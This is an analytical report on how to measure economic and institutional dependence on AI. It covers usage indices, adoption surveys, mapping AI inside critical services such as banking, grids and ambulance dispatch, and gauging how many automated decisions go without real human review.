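AI companies have records of what people typed, so they can measure use without relying on users' memory. The best-known publication based on such records is Anthropic's Economic Index. For the June 2026 edition, the company sampled conversations with Claude continuously and used AI classifiers to label each one by its purpose, the occupation whose work it resembled and what it produced. In the ordinary chat product and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, about 17 percent of conversations produced an explanation and 15 percent a document or report. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

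The Index also scores how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while apps, games and presentations score high because they involve many choices. Conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, score 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that difference arises because people hand over more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation for writing a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

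Of the published adoption statistics, this scale comes closest to showing whether people still do the work themselves, but it can't show whether they could. A request for Claude to build a website might score 4 whether it comes from a shopkeeper, who gains something she never had, or from a software firm that is losing a skill because its engineers are gradually forgetting how to build one.

Anthropic also surveyed its users and matched about 9,700 responses to usage records. People who delegated the most to AI reported learning as much as everyone else, and were more likely to think that AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and don't rule out skill erosion. The sample is also unrepresentative. Only 12 percent of respondents were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, which employ 4 percent of American workers.

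Usage records from a single company leave out its competitors' customers, everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, and older systems like the Postal Service's address readers. They also contain nobody who doesn't use AI, so on their own they can't give an adoption rate. Bick and colleagues set out the difficulty in a simple formula:

Cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ

Here Cₜ is the number of chats about task t, ωₜ is the amount of that task in the economy, aₜ is the share of it that people do with AI, and nₜ is the number of chats needed to help with the task once. A company sees only Cₜ. If chats about contracts double, perhaps lawyers are writing twice as many contracts, or twice as many lawyers are using AI, or each contract now needs twice as many chats. Some companies count each message as a chat. By that count, going from 13 rounds to a single prompt for the same blog post would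 cut measured usage by 92 percent, although the person would be doing much less of the work.

The classifiers add errors of their own, since they usually don't know the user's job. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The other users are mostly editing as part of another task, such as preparing a legal brief. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found correlations below 0.4 between every pair of sources. The sources differ too much on which tasks people use AI for to support an alarm about any particular task yet.

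### A combined index

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index that would combine representative surveys of who uses AI with large AI companies' data on how much it is used. The companies already measure use in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The index would convert each company's figures into a common unit, "Normalized Token Equivalents", and break the totals down by industry and region. Companies would remove identifying details before sharing data, and the US standards agency, NIST, would set the rules for counting. The index is partly intended as an early warning. For example, a surge in AI use in legal services might foreshadow falling demand for some lawyers.

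Such an index would clearly improve on existing measures, because it would be nearly continuous and would distinguish a firm that tried a chatbot once from one that uses it heavily. But a count of tokens, like a count of queries, doesn't measure how much each use matters. In Anthropic's data, conversations that resemble a pharmacist's work use about a twentieth as many tokens as those that resemble a statistical assistant's, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. The token count would also rise if a new model reasoned longer about the same questions. For measuring dependence, the breakdown by industry would be more useful than the total, because it would show which industries to investigate.

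### Spending

Spending records are hard to fake, and they include subscriptions that people forget to report. But many published figures measure the supply of AI rather than how much it is used. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital investments of $412 billion in 2025, about 1.3 percent of American GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Not all of that was for AI, and data centres built in one year serve customers around the world for many years afterwards.

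Spending by users would be a better measure. One survey of finance chiefs counts a firm as having adopted AI if it invested in AI over the past year, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Codebook*. Under that rule, a law firm whose staff rely on a free chatbot hasn't adopted AI. Nor, probably, has a hospital whose records supplier added AI features at no extra charge, since its finance chief would have seen no separate bill for them. Brookings notes that national accounts treat much of what firms spend on building their own AI systems as ordinary running costs, and that free and bundled services account for much of the value of AI. Spending data therefore miss much of the AI inside bought products.

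### Adoption as a warning

The Census Bureau publishes new figures on AI adoption every two weeks. Firms also seem able to roughly predict their own adoption, though their 2023 forecasts were too high. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and about 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. If expected use jumps in one industry, officials have about six months to find out which tasks firms there plan to hand over to AI and whether anyone is maintaining the old method.

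The adoption rate becomes a poor measure of dependence once adoption is high. If the Bureau asked the benefits agency the Census question, the agency would answer yes every time, from the day it stopped recruiting caseworkers to the day it had too few left to manage without AI. Across a whole industry, the rate would rise, level off as the last firms adopted AI, and stay level while fallbacks continued to disappear. Someone watching only that rate might think dependence had stopped growing.

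A rising adoption rate doesn't show whether AI is adding to what people can do or replacing them. Two hospitals could use the same software for reading scans, with the same adoption rate and perhaps the same licence fee, but use it differently. In one, radiologists read each scan and then compare their view with the software's. In the other, they look only at scans the software has flagged. After five years, the radiologists in the first hospital would have read thousands of ordinary scans unaided, and those in the second very few.

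The Census Bureau tried to measure this difference with extra survey questions on AI, asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 66 percent said it only helped workers with their tasks, and most of those that had replaced tasks had replaced just a few. Among all firms, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at firms that had put AI into business functions and spent money on reorganising around it. Once the analysis accounted for both factors, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not associated with falling employment.

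This is a correlation, and shrinking firms may turn to AI to save money. It still suggests that counting the functions that run on AI should take priority over counting the people who use it. But employment is an imperfect measure of whether a firm could still do the work without AI. A bank that moves its payment checkers to the sales team will report no change in employment, but after a few years those people will be little help with payments.

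The Bureau already asks about 15 business functions, and about training and changes to workflow. It could also ask whether the business could keep each function going for a month without AI, and when it last did so. Many firms would answer the first question too optimistically because they have never tried it, but they would be less likely to get the date wrong.

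## Finding where AI sits inside critical services

A business can say when it last made payments without AI only if someone there knows which steps of a payment use AI, and often nobody does. To find out, someone has to map the service by going through it step by step, listing the AI components it relies on and recording what would happen without each one. Mapping takes far longer than answering a survey, so it makes sense to start with *critical services*, such as payments, electricity and hospital care, whose interruption would quickly harm many people.

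### Making the map

Mapping starts with a list of critical services, which governments have often already made. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has identified 55 "national critical functions", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*. The list names functions, such as supplying water, rather than organisations, which helps because one function often involves several organisations.

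Each service then needs an impact tolerance, which is a limit on how much disruption is bearable. Regulators already require British banks and insurers to list their important services, set a tolerance for each, map what each relies on, and show that they could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario. These duties took full effect in 2025 and cover AI like any other technology, as *The AI Resilience Gap* points out. The limit applies to the whole service, so managers should base it on what customers or patients can bear. If they look at the software first, they may choose a limit that the software can easily meet.

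Suppose an ambulance control room decides it can tolerate at most 30 minutes in which callers wait more than two minutes for an answer. To find the AI, the mapper follows one emergency call from the first ring until the ambulance arrives, and asks at each step what produced the information or decision. This control room has three AI components. Its own analysts built a demand forecast that sets the number of call handlers on each shift. It bought a program that suggests how urgent each call is. The supplier of its phone system added automatic transcription in a routine update, which nobody in the control room ordered. The mapper might find the transcription by asking the supplier, by checking which outside services the computers connect to, or by sitting next to a call handler for an afternoon.

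The mapper then records what happens if each component stops. If the forecast stops, managers can reuse last month's shifts for a while. Losing the transcription is more serious. Call handlers can type instead, but that lengthens each call from six minutes to eight, so handling the 90 calls that arrive in the busiest hour takes twelve handlers rather than nine. If ten are on duty, they can answer only 75 calls an hour, and the queue grows by 15 an hour. After ten minutes new callers are waiting two minutes, and half an hour later the service reaches the limit of its impact tolerance. The control room therefore has 40 minutes to bring in at least two more handlers, and the map should record whether it could.

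### Software that keeps running but gives wrong answers

A component can also fail without stopping. In an example from *The AI Resilience Gap*, a lender uses a model to score loan applications and gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time, but its scores fit the new customers less and less well. Outage-monitoring software detects no problem. The paper's term for this is *silent degradation*. It can also happen when an outside supplier changes the underlying model.

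A limit on hours of outage can't catch this, so the paper also recommends a limit on errors, with regular tests and a threshold for switching to the fallback. The lender might run the model every week on 500 past applications whose right answers it knows. The model normally gets ten of them, or 2 percent, wrong. If the lender treats 20 or more errors as a failure, chance alone will cause a false alarm less than once in five years. If the true error rate rises to 6 percent, one week's test will catch it about 98 percent of the time.

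Those odds apply only if the test applications resemble current ones. If the lender keeps testing with last year's customers, the model can pass every week while it misjudges the new ones. Better test cases are slow to collect because the lender may not learn for a year or more which new customers repay. A model that runs on an outside company's computers is even harder to monitor because the company may change it without notice.

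### Ranking the components

A large bank's map may list hundreds of components, and the bank can't rehearse working without all of them. Jonathan Shelby, the Oxford researcher who wrote *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposed a "criticality-substitutability matrix" in July 2026 to rank them. Criticality is how badly a component's failure would damage an important service, and the matrix rates it simply as high or low. For substitutability it adds one class to the degradable and irreducible components described earlier. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. Together the two ratings give four tiers:

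| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, seek assurances from the provider, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set an impact tolerance for running without the component, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
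| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The tiers leave out components that are degradable and of low criticality, which presumably belong in Tier 4.

The matrix works well for a bank worried about losing a supplier. Tier 2 is too broad for measuring dependence on AI as a whole, because it includes components that only another AI could replace. Suppose three rival companies sell programs that read mortgage applications, but the bank no longer employs anyone who can review them without one. The bank's program belongs in Tier 2 if the bank loses one vendor, and in Tier 1 if the bank loses all machine learning. A mapper should therefore assign each component a tier for each withdrawal scenario.

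In one of Shelby's cases, a bank checks payments for signs of crime with a rules engine, which applies fixed rules such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. The bank then replaces the engine with a machine-learning model. While the bank keeps the engine ready for use, the model is degradable and sits in Tier 2. If the bank retires the engine and has no other non-AI method, the model moves to Tier 1. The model checks the same payments before and after the bank retires the engine, so only a record of the fallback shows the change in tier.

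Keeping the engine may not be enough either. Shelby argues that a documented fallback offers no protection if it has no resources behind it. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it deteriorate, he calls the fallback "fictional" and the component irreducible, whatever is written in the register. People count as a fallback only if the firm still employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise it often enough.

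A fallback can work and still be unusable if there are too few staff to run it. In an invented example, the payments bank handles 400,000 payments a day. Its model flags 0.3 percent of them, or 1,200, which 20 analysts can clear at 60 a day each. The old engine was cruder and flagged 2 percent, or 8,000 a day, which would take 134 analysts. If the bank went back to the engine with its present staff, 6,800 payments a day would go unchecked and be held up, and the backlog would pass 20,000 on the third day. The engine would still work and the register would list it correctly, but a rehearsal would show within hours that the bank had too few analysts to rely on it.

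Shelby sees the same danger in customer service. If a bank's AI assistant answers most queries but the call centre could take over, the assistant is in Tier 2. Each cut to the call centre saves money immediately but also moves the assistant closer to Tier 1, so it can end up there without anyone deciding that it should.

### Finance

Banks and insurers have published more about where they use AI than most other critical sectors. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey them every two years. The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75 percent of firms used AI and that outside suppliers provided a third of the uses. The fourth, published under the same title in October 2026, covers 196 firms, of which 86 percent used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

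Firms in the survey also rate how important each system is, which makes the survey more useful for measuring dependence than most adoption statistics. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all AI systems in 2026 but 53 percent of those that firms rated highly material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In 2024, they provided 35 percent of the highly material systems.

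Over the same two years, the number of highly material systems rose, but their share of the total fell from 16 percent to 7 percent, so the total number of systems must have grown by a factor of at least 16/7, or about 2.3. The share fell because firms added many minor uses, not because AI became less important to them. Suppliers' share of the highly material systems rose from 35 to 53 percent, so the number that come from suppliers must have grown by at least half. Some of this growth may come from a change in who answered, as the regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between years.

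Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In Wraight's account, 24 percent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77 percent for the AI they built, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and on contracts. If an AI system that checks payments fails, a contract may get the bank compensation later, but it doesn't replace the checks in the meantime. The part of the map that covers the most important systems therefore depends largely on what suppliers choose to tell their customers.

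Many firms also rely on the same few suppliers. In 2024 the three largest accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms named and 44 percent of the model providers, according to FIN, a news service on financial regulation. In 2026 the three largest had 79 percent of relationships for cloud and computing power. About 40 percent of respondents rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern today, and 63 percent expect to do so within three years.

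Britain has begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly. In April 2026, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the powers to do so were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On 13 July regulators started overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties". The regulators can set resilience standards for these companies, require them to test how they would cope with a disruption, and demand reports of serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist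 AI developer, so a bank that buys a model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is using a supplier outside the scheme. Even for the nine, the oversight covers only particular services.

The European Union has come closer to a common record of which digital suppliers critical services depend on. Since January 2025 its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. For each service behind a critical function, firms use the European Commission's template to record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan, whether they could bring the service in-house, and how severe the impact would be if it stopped. European supervisors used the registers to name 19 critical providers in November 2025.

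These are almost the same questions one would need to answer to fill in Shelby's matrix. But a register of contracts leaves out models that a firm built itself. The template's list of service types, which dates from 2024, also has no entry for AI, so a fraud filter and a payroll program can both appear as rented software. The template has no question about whether staff could do the work by hand. Other countries are mostly further behind. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data and common definitions.

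### Energy, transport, health and government

For electricity and transport, the evidence consists mostly of expert descriptions, with few counts. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment research institute in Washington, that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to displace staff gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

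Whether AI is essential to a particular grid depends on what it does there. Infrastructure operators use it for anything from dashboards to managing electricity load in real time, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. An engineer can go back to reading the instruments if a dashboard fails, but controllers may have only minutes to take over if real-time load management does. Real-time use seems to be growing. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that early adopters are moving AI into the control loop, the cycle in which a machine measures a physical process and adjusts it. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. The programme for an October 2026 National Academies workshop, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity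 System*, still listed as a topic whether it is realistic to expect AI agents to run a grid autonomously, which suggests that few grids, if any, work this way yet.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so it depends on some of the same services that depend on it. This matters most after a blackout. If a grid operator's AI runs in a data centre powered by the same grid, the operator may lose the AI just when it has to restart the grid. Backup generators at the data centre would help for a while, but not if the phone and data lines between the data centre and the operator had failed. The map should therefore include what each AI component needs to run, and the fallback has to work without those things too.

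AI can also fail in a crisis even when it still has power. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI copes with the kinds of uncertainty found in its training data but struggles when one failure sets off another in ways the data didn't cover. For a grid operator, the scenario worth planning for is a storm in which power lines and communications fail while the AI makes poor decisions. A map that considers one failure at a time will make the fallback look better than it is.

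In the United States, the government can't map where critical services use AI from its own records, because about 80 percent of the owners and operators of critical infrastructure are private companies, according to OpenMined. A 2023 executive order told the federal agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks of AI in that sector, according to CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

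In health care, the US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. The list doesn't record how many hospitals use each device. It also leaves out software that doesn't count as a medical device, such as programs that schedule operations or write up doctors' notes, though a hospital could depend on those just as heavily.

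Governments publish inventories of their own AI too. In the 2024 US inventory, federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. The Department of Defense doesn't have to take part, so Claude's work on the Pentagon's classified networks would not have appeared. British departments must publish a record of each algorithm that significantly influences decisions about the public. The form includes a question about how officials did the job before they had the tool. The answer is a good starting point for anyone looking for a fallback, although the old process may no longer exist. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 of these records in January 2025, probably because departments had failed to publish records rather than because they used few algorithms.

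A mark for rights or safety is also a poor guide to how far a service depends on an AI system. *The AI Resilience Gap* distinguishes rules for checking whether an AI system is fit to rely on from rules for checking whether a service would survive the system's failure, and these inventories serve mainly the first purpose. A program that sorts incoming letters for the benefits agency would probably get no mark, because it decides nothing about anyone's rights, but claims would no longer reach the caseworkers if it stopped.

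### Where maps go wrong

Every map will miss some components. A mapper can estimate how many by searching twice with different methods. Suppose staff interviews find 40 AI components, network records show 30, and 24 appear in both. The network records caught 24 of the 40 that staff knew about, or 60 percent. If they caught 60 percent of all components, there are 30/0.6, or 50, in total. The two searches together found 46, so about four are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and with AI they often aren't. Staff may not know about a component that runs on a supplier's own computers, and the network records may not show it either, so the true number is probably higher.

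A complete map of where one firm uses AI may not show which suppliers it shares with other firms. Imagine ten banks that buy fraud detection from five vendors, two banks to each vendor. Four of the vendors have built their products on the same company's model. Each bank's register names another of the five vendors as its substitute. If the shared model fails, eight banks lose their fraud detection at once, and most of their substitutes fail too. All eight then turn to the fifth vendor, which has only ever served two banks. No bank could have seen this risk in its own register, but a regulator could have if it had collected all ten registers and they also listed the vendors' suppliers.

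The same thing can happen inside a single bank. Shelby describes one that uses the same outside model for customer service, office tools and reading documents when new customers join. The bank might tolerate losing any one of these uses, and the team responsible for it would rate it accordingly. Losing them all at once could be far worse, so the bank should rate the provider as well as each use.

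Many published figures count uses of AI without regard to importance, and the British survey shows how misleading that can be. A better figure would be the share of critical services that have at least one Tier 1 component. A city might have ten critical services and 200 AI systems, of which six, or 3 percent, are in Tier 1. Without AI, one of the ten services would stop if all six systems are in ambulance dispatch, but six would stop if each system is in a different service. If the city then bought 200 AI programs for drafting newsletters, the share of systems in Tier 1 would fall to 1.5 percent, but the same number of services would stop without AI.

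## Measuring the share of decisions made without human review

A map can show that ambulance dispatch runs through AI, but not whether a dispatcher checks each of the AI's suggestions before an ambulance leaves. The *unreviewed share* measures this as the proportion of decisions that take effect without a person examining them. It is relevant to dependence because people lose practice at decisions they no longer make. Analysts can disagree about both the number of unreviewed decisions and the total number of decisions.

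### What counts as one decision

If a bank handles 400,000 payments a day and analysts review only the 1,200 that its model flags, 99.7 percent of payments go through unreviewed. A manager could also truthfully report an unreviewed share of zero by counting only the payments the bank stopped, since an analyst looked at every one. The first figure is better because letting a payment through is also a decision, and it is the one a fraudster hopes for. The count should therefore include decisions to do nothing.

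Weighting decisions by value changes the share again. If the day's payments total £200 million and the flagged ones, which tend to be large, total £30 million, then 85 percent of the money moves unreviewed. An analyst could instead weight by the number of people affected, so that a file paying 50,000 pensions counts for more than one person's rent, or by reversibility, because a bank can usually undo a mistaken card payment but may never recover an instant transfer to a fraudster. For most purposes it is enough to publish the unweighted share of all decisions that go unreviewed, alongside the same share for decisions that are hard to undo. With a single weighted score, readers couldn't tell a million trivial decisions from a few disastrous ones.

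Choosing the threshold at which the model flags a payment should not count as deciding all 400,000 cases, though the bank might argue that it does. If it counted, the unreviewed share would be zero for any system that a person once configured. It is still worth recording who can change the threshold, since that setting affects every payment.

### From advice to no review

The benefits agency could involve its caseworkers in four ways:

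- The AI advises. A caseworker reads the claim and decides, with the AI's suggestion alongside.
- A person approves each decision. The AI decides the claim, but nothing happens until a caseworker confirms it.
- A person can intervene. Decisions take effect automatically, while a supervisor watches and can stop or reverse them.
- No one looks.

The unreviewed share includes every decision of the last kind, plus those the supervisor could have stopped but never opened. The agency may use all four methods in the same week, for example paying simple claims automatically and sending large ones to a caseworker, so it has to count decisions rather than systems.

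Few published figures measure the share of decisions made without human review. The Bank of England and FCA ask in their survey how far each AI system decides alone, but they count a fraud filter that makes 400,000 decisions a day the same as a tool that someone uses twice a week. Anthropic's autonomy scale rates how much Claude decides in a conversation, not whether anyone checks the result. The British and American government inventories also list systems rather than decisions. They would be far more useful if each entry gave how many decisions the system made last year, how many a person reviewed before they took effect, and how many of those the person changed.

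### The legal line

European law treats fully automated decisions as a separate category. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

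Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score but refused, citing trade secrecy, to say how it had weighted her data. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

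The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a lender relies on a score that heavily, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

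The court's conclusion rests on a factual finding about what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could be a decision at one bank and advice at another, and the scoring company couldn't tell which from its own records. Measuring the unreviewed share therefore requires checking how often the outcome follows the score. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants score below a bank's usual cut-off and its loan officers refuse 980 of them. The bank would report that a person decided every case, but on the court's reasoning the score probably decided them.

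A high rate of agreement can also mean that the score is good. To find out, the bank could have other officers read a sample of the same files without seeing the score. If they also refuse about 98 percent, the score has little effect on the decisions. If they refuse only 70 percent, the score is changing the decision in many cases.

Article 22 can apply to quite small decisions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. But Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to an AI that balances an electricity grid. It also doesn't require organisations to publish how many automated decisions they make.

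The rule may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, keeps the prohibition but clarifies the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier to automate decisions that people can still make. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own.

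### What online platforms report

The largest public record of automated decisions comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act. When an online platform removes or restricts something a user has posted, it must send the user a statement of reasons that includes whether the decision was automated. The European Commission has collected these statements in its public *DSA Transparency Database* since September 2023. In early September 2026, the database's front page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

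That percentage is less informative than it looks because a few companies dominate the total. A monthly summary of the same data, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, shows that Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of statements a month for removing product listings, out of about 630 million from all platforms. If Google Shopping changed how it labels its decisions, the percentage could move by tens of points even with no change in human review.

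The labels are also unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025, and compared them with the platforms' periodic reports. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although they described extensive automated moderation in their reports. Pinterest marked 99 percent of its decisions as partially automated in the database, but gave a very high fully automated share in its report. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, which the researchers consider implausible because it acted on practically all of those posts on the day they appeared.

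The possible error is large. TikTok's fully automated decisions were about 154 million, or 24 percent of the eight platforms' total. If Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest had also marked all their decisions as fully automated, the share would be about 89 percent. Reporting a single figure for these platforms requires deciding which of two companies' contradictory accounts to believe. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), an earlier study of 439 million statements, concluded that platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically.

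Many decisions never reach the database. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its rules, but the database held only 170,000 of them. X reported 21 million such actions and filed none. The database also leaves out decisions to do nothing. By Facebook's own figures, its automated systems catch 52 percent of the posts they should act on. The rest stay up, at least until somebody complains, and no statement records the decision to leave them up.

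Users can challenge a removal, but this doesn't always lead to a real review. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't hand over the content the centre needs to judge the decision. An analyst should therefore count a decision as reviewed on appeal only if the reviewer could see the evidence.

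### What AI agents do unsupervised

Counting gets harder with AI agents, which work through a task in many steps by running code, searching files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats each use of a tool as the unit to count. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool uses by agents that customers had built on Claude, and had Claude classify each one from its context. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

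Anthropic treats the 73 percent as an upper bound. When its staff checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. On the other hand, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. A person can also count as involved without having examined the particular action. The sample counts single steps, so an agent that edits a file 200 times has 200 times the weight of one that sends a single payment.

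The 0.8 percent amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions, but the two percentages don't show how many of these had a person involved. The number could be anywhere from none to all of them, and it matters more for judging risk than either percentage. People were involved less often in harder work, taking part in 87 percent of tool uses on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 percent on the most complex.

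Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5 to 9 percent, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

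That is a reasonable interpretation, but the data don't show whether users were watching closely or were away during the 91 percent of turns they didn't interrupt. Not every interruption is a form of review either, since 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Watching and stepping in may work less well in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have improved a lot since, so the percentages are probably out of date.

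Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, because it says this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company sells agents, so it would benefit from fewer approvals. Its argument still has merit, because a person can click "approve" without examining anything.

### Testing whether reviewers review

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to it when one shouldn't. They stress that overreliance is a behavior, not an attitude, so asking reviewers whether they trust the AI won't measure it. They add that people short of time or attention may accept an answer without checking it. An office can look for this by tracking how often reviewers override the AI, how long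 they spend on each decision, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

The *override rate* is the proportion of the AI's decisions that reviewers change. A rate of 1 percent could mean that reviewers corrected every error, if the AI got 1 percent of claims wrong. But if the AI got 5 percent wrong, they missed at least four errors in five. Interpreting the override rate therefore requires an independent estimate of the AI's error rate, for example from caseworkers who decide a random sample of claims from scratch.

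Time per decision is easier to collect because most case-handling software records it. A reviewer who clears 400 files in a seven-hour shift spends an average of 63 seconds on each. If a file takes four minutes to read, the reviewer can't be reading most of them. But the average can mislead, because someone who spends ten minutes on each hard case and five seconds on each of the rest may be working sensibly. A better measure is how many approvals took less time than anyone would need to read the file. Once reviewers know about this measure, some will leave files open longer without reading them.

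The most direct test is a *seeded-error test*, in which an office slips in cases that reviewers ought to reject and counts how many they catch. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this to expose people who are rubber-stamping an AI's decisions. If reviewers approve a planted case, the office has to withdraw it before it takes effect, so that it doesn't, for example, pay a claimant who doesn't exist.

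The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the catch rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 27 to 54 percent. With 400 planted errors, the uncertainty shrinks to about 5 percentage points either way.

Suppose an agency uses AI to make a million decisions a year. People review 30 percent of them and catch 40 percent of the errors planted in those they review, so the effective review rate is 30 percent of 40 percent, or 12 percent. If the AI gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, it makes 20,000 errors. Reviewers see about 6,000 of these and catch 2,400, and the other 17,600 take effect. The agency could truthfully tell the public that it reviews 30 percent of decisions, but people would probably think they were much better protected than they are.

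The multiplication assumes that errors are as common among unreviewed decisions as among reviewed ones, which may not be true because many systems send doubtful cases to a person. It also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The table shows how much these two assumptions affect the result.

| Situation | Errors that reach a reviewer | Errors the reviewer catches | Effective review |
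|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| The AI sends doubtful cases to reviewers | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Real errors are harder to spot | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Both | 70% | 20% | 14% |

The method also depends on reviewers behaving normally during the test and on the agency correcting the errors they catch. A commenter on the forum post argues that planted errors mostly test for failures that somebody expected, and that an institution may respond slowly to a correctly identified error, or avoid responding for fear of liability. An agency should therefore follow some planted cases to the end and record whether anyone fixed the decision in time.

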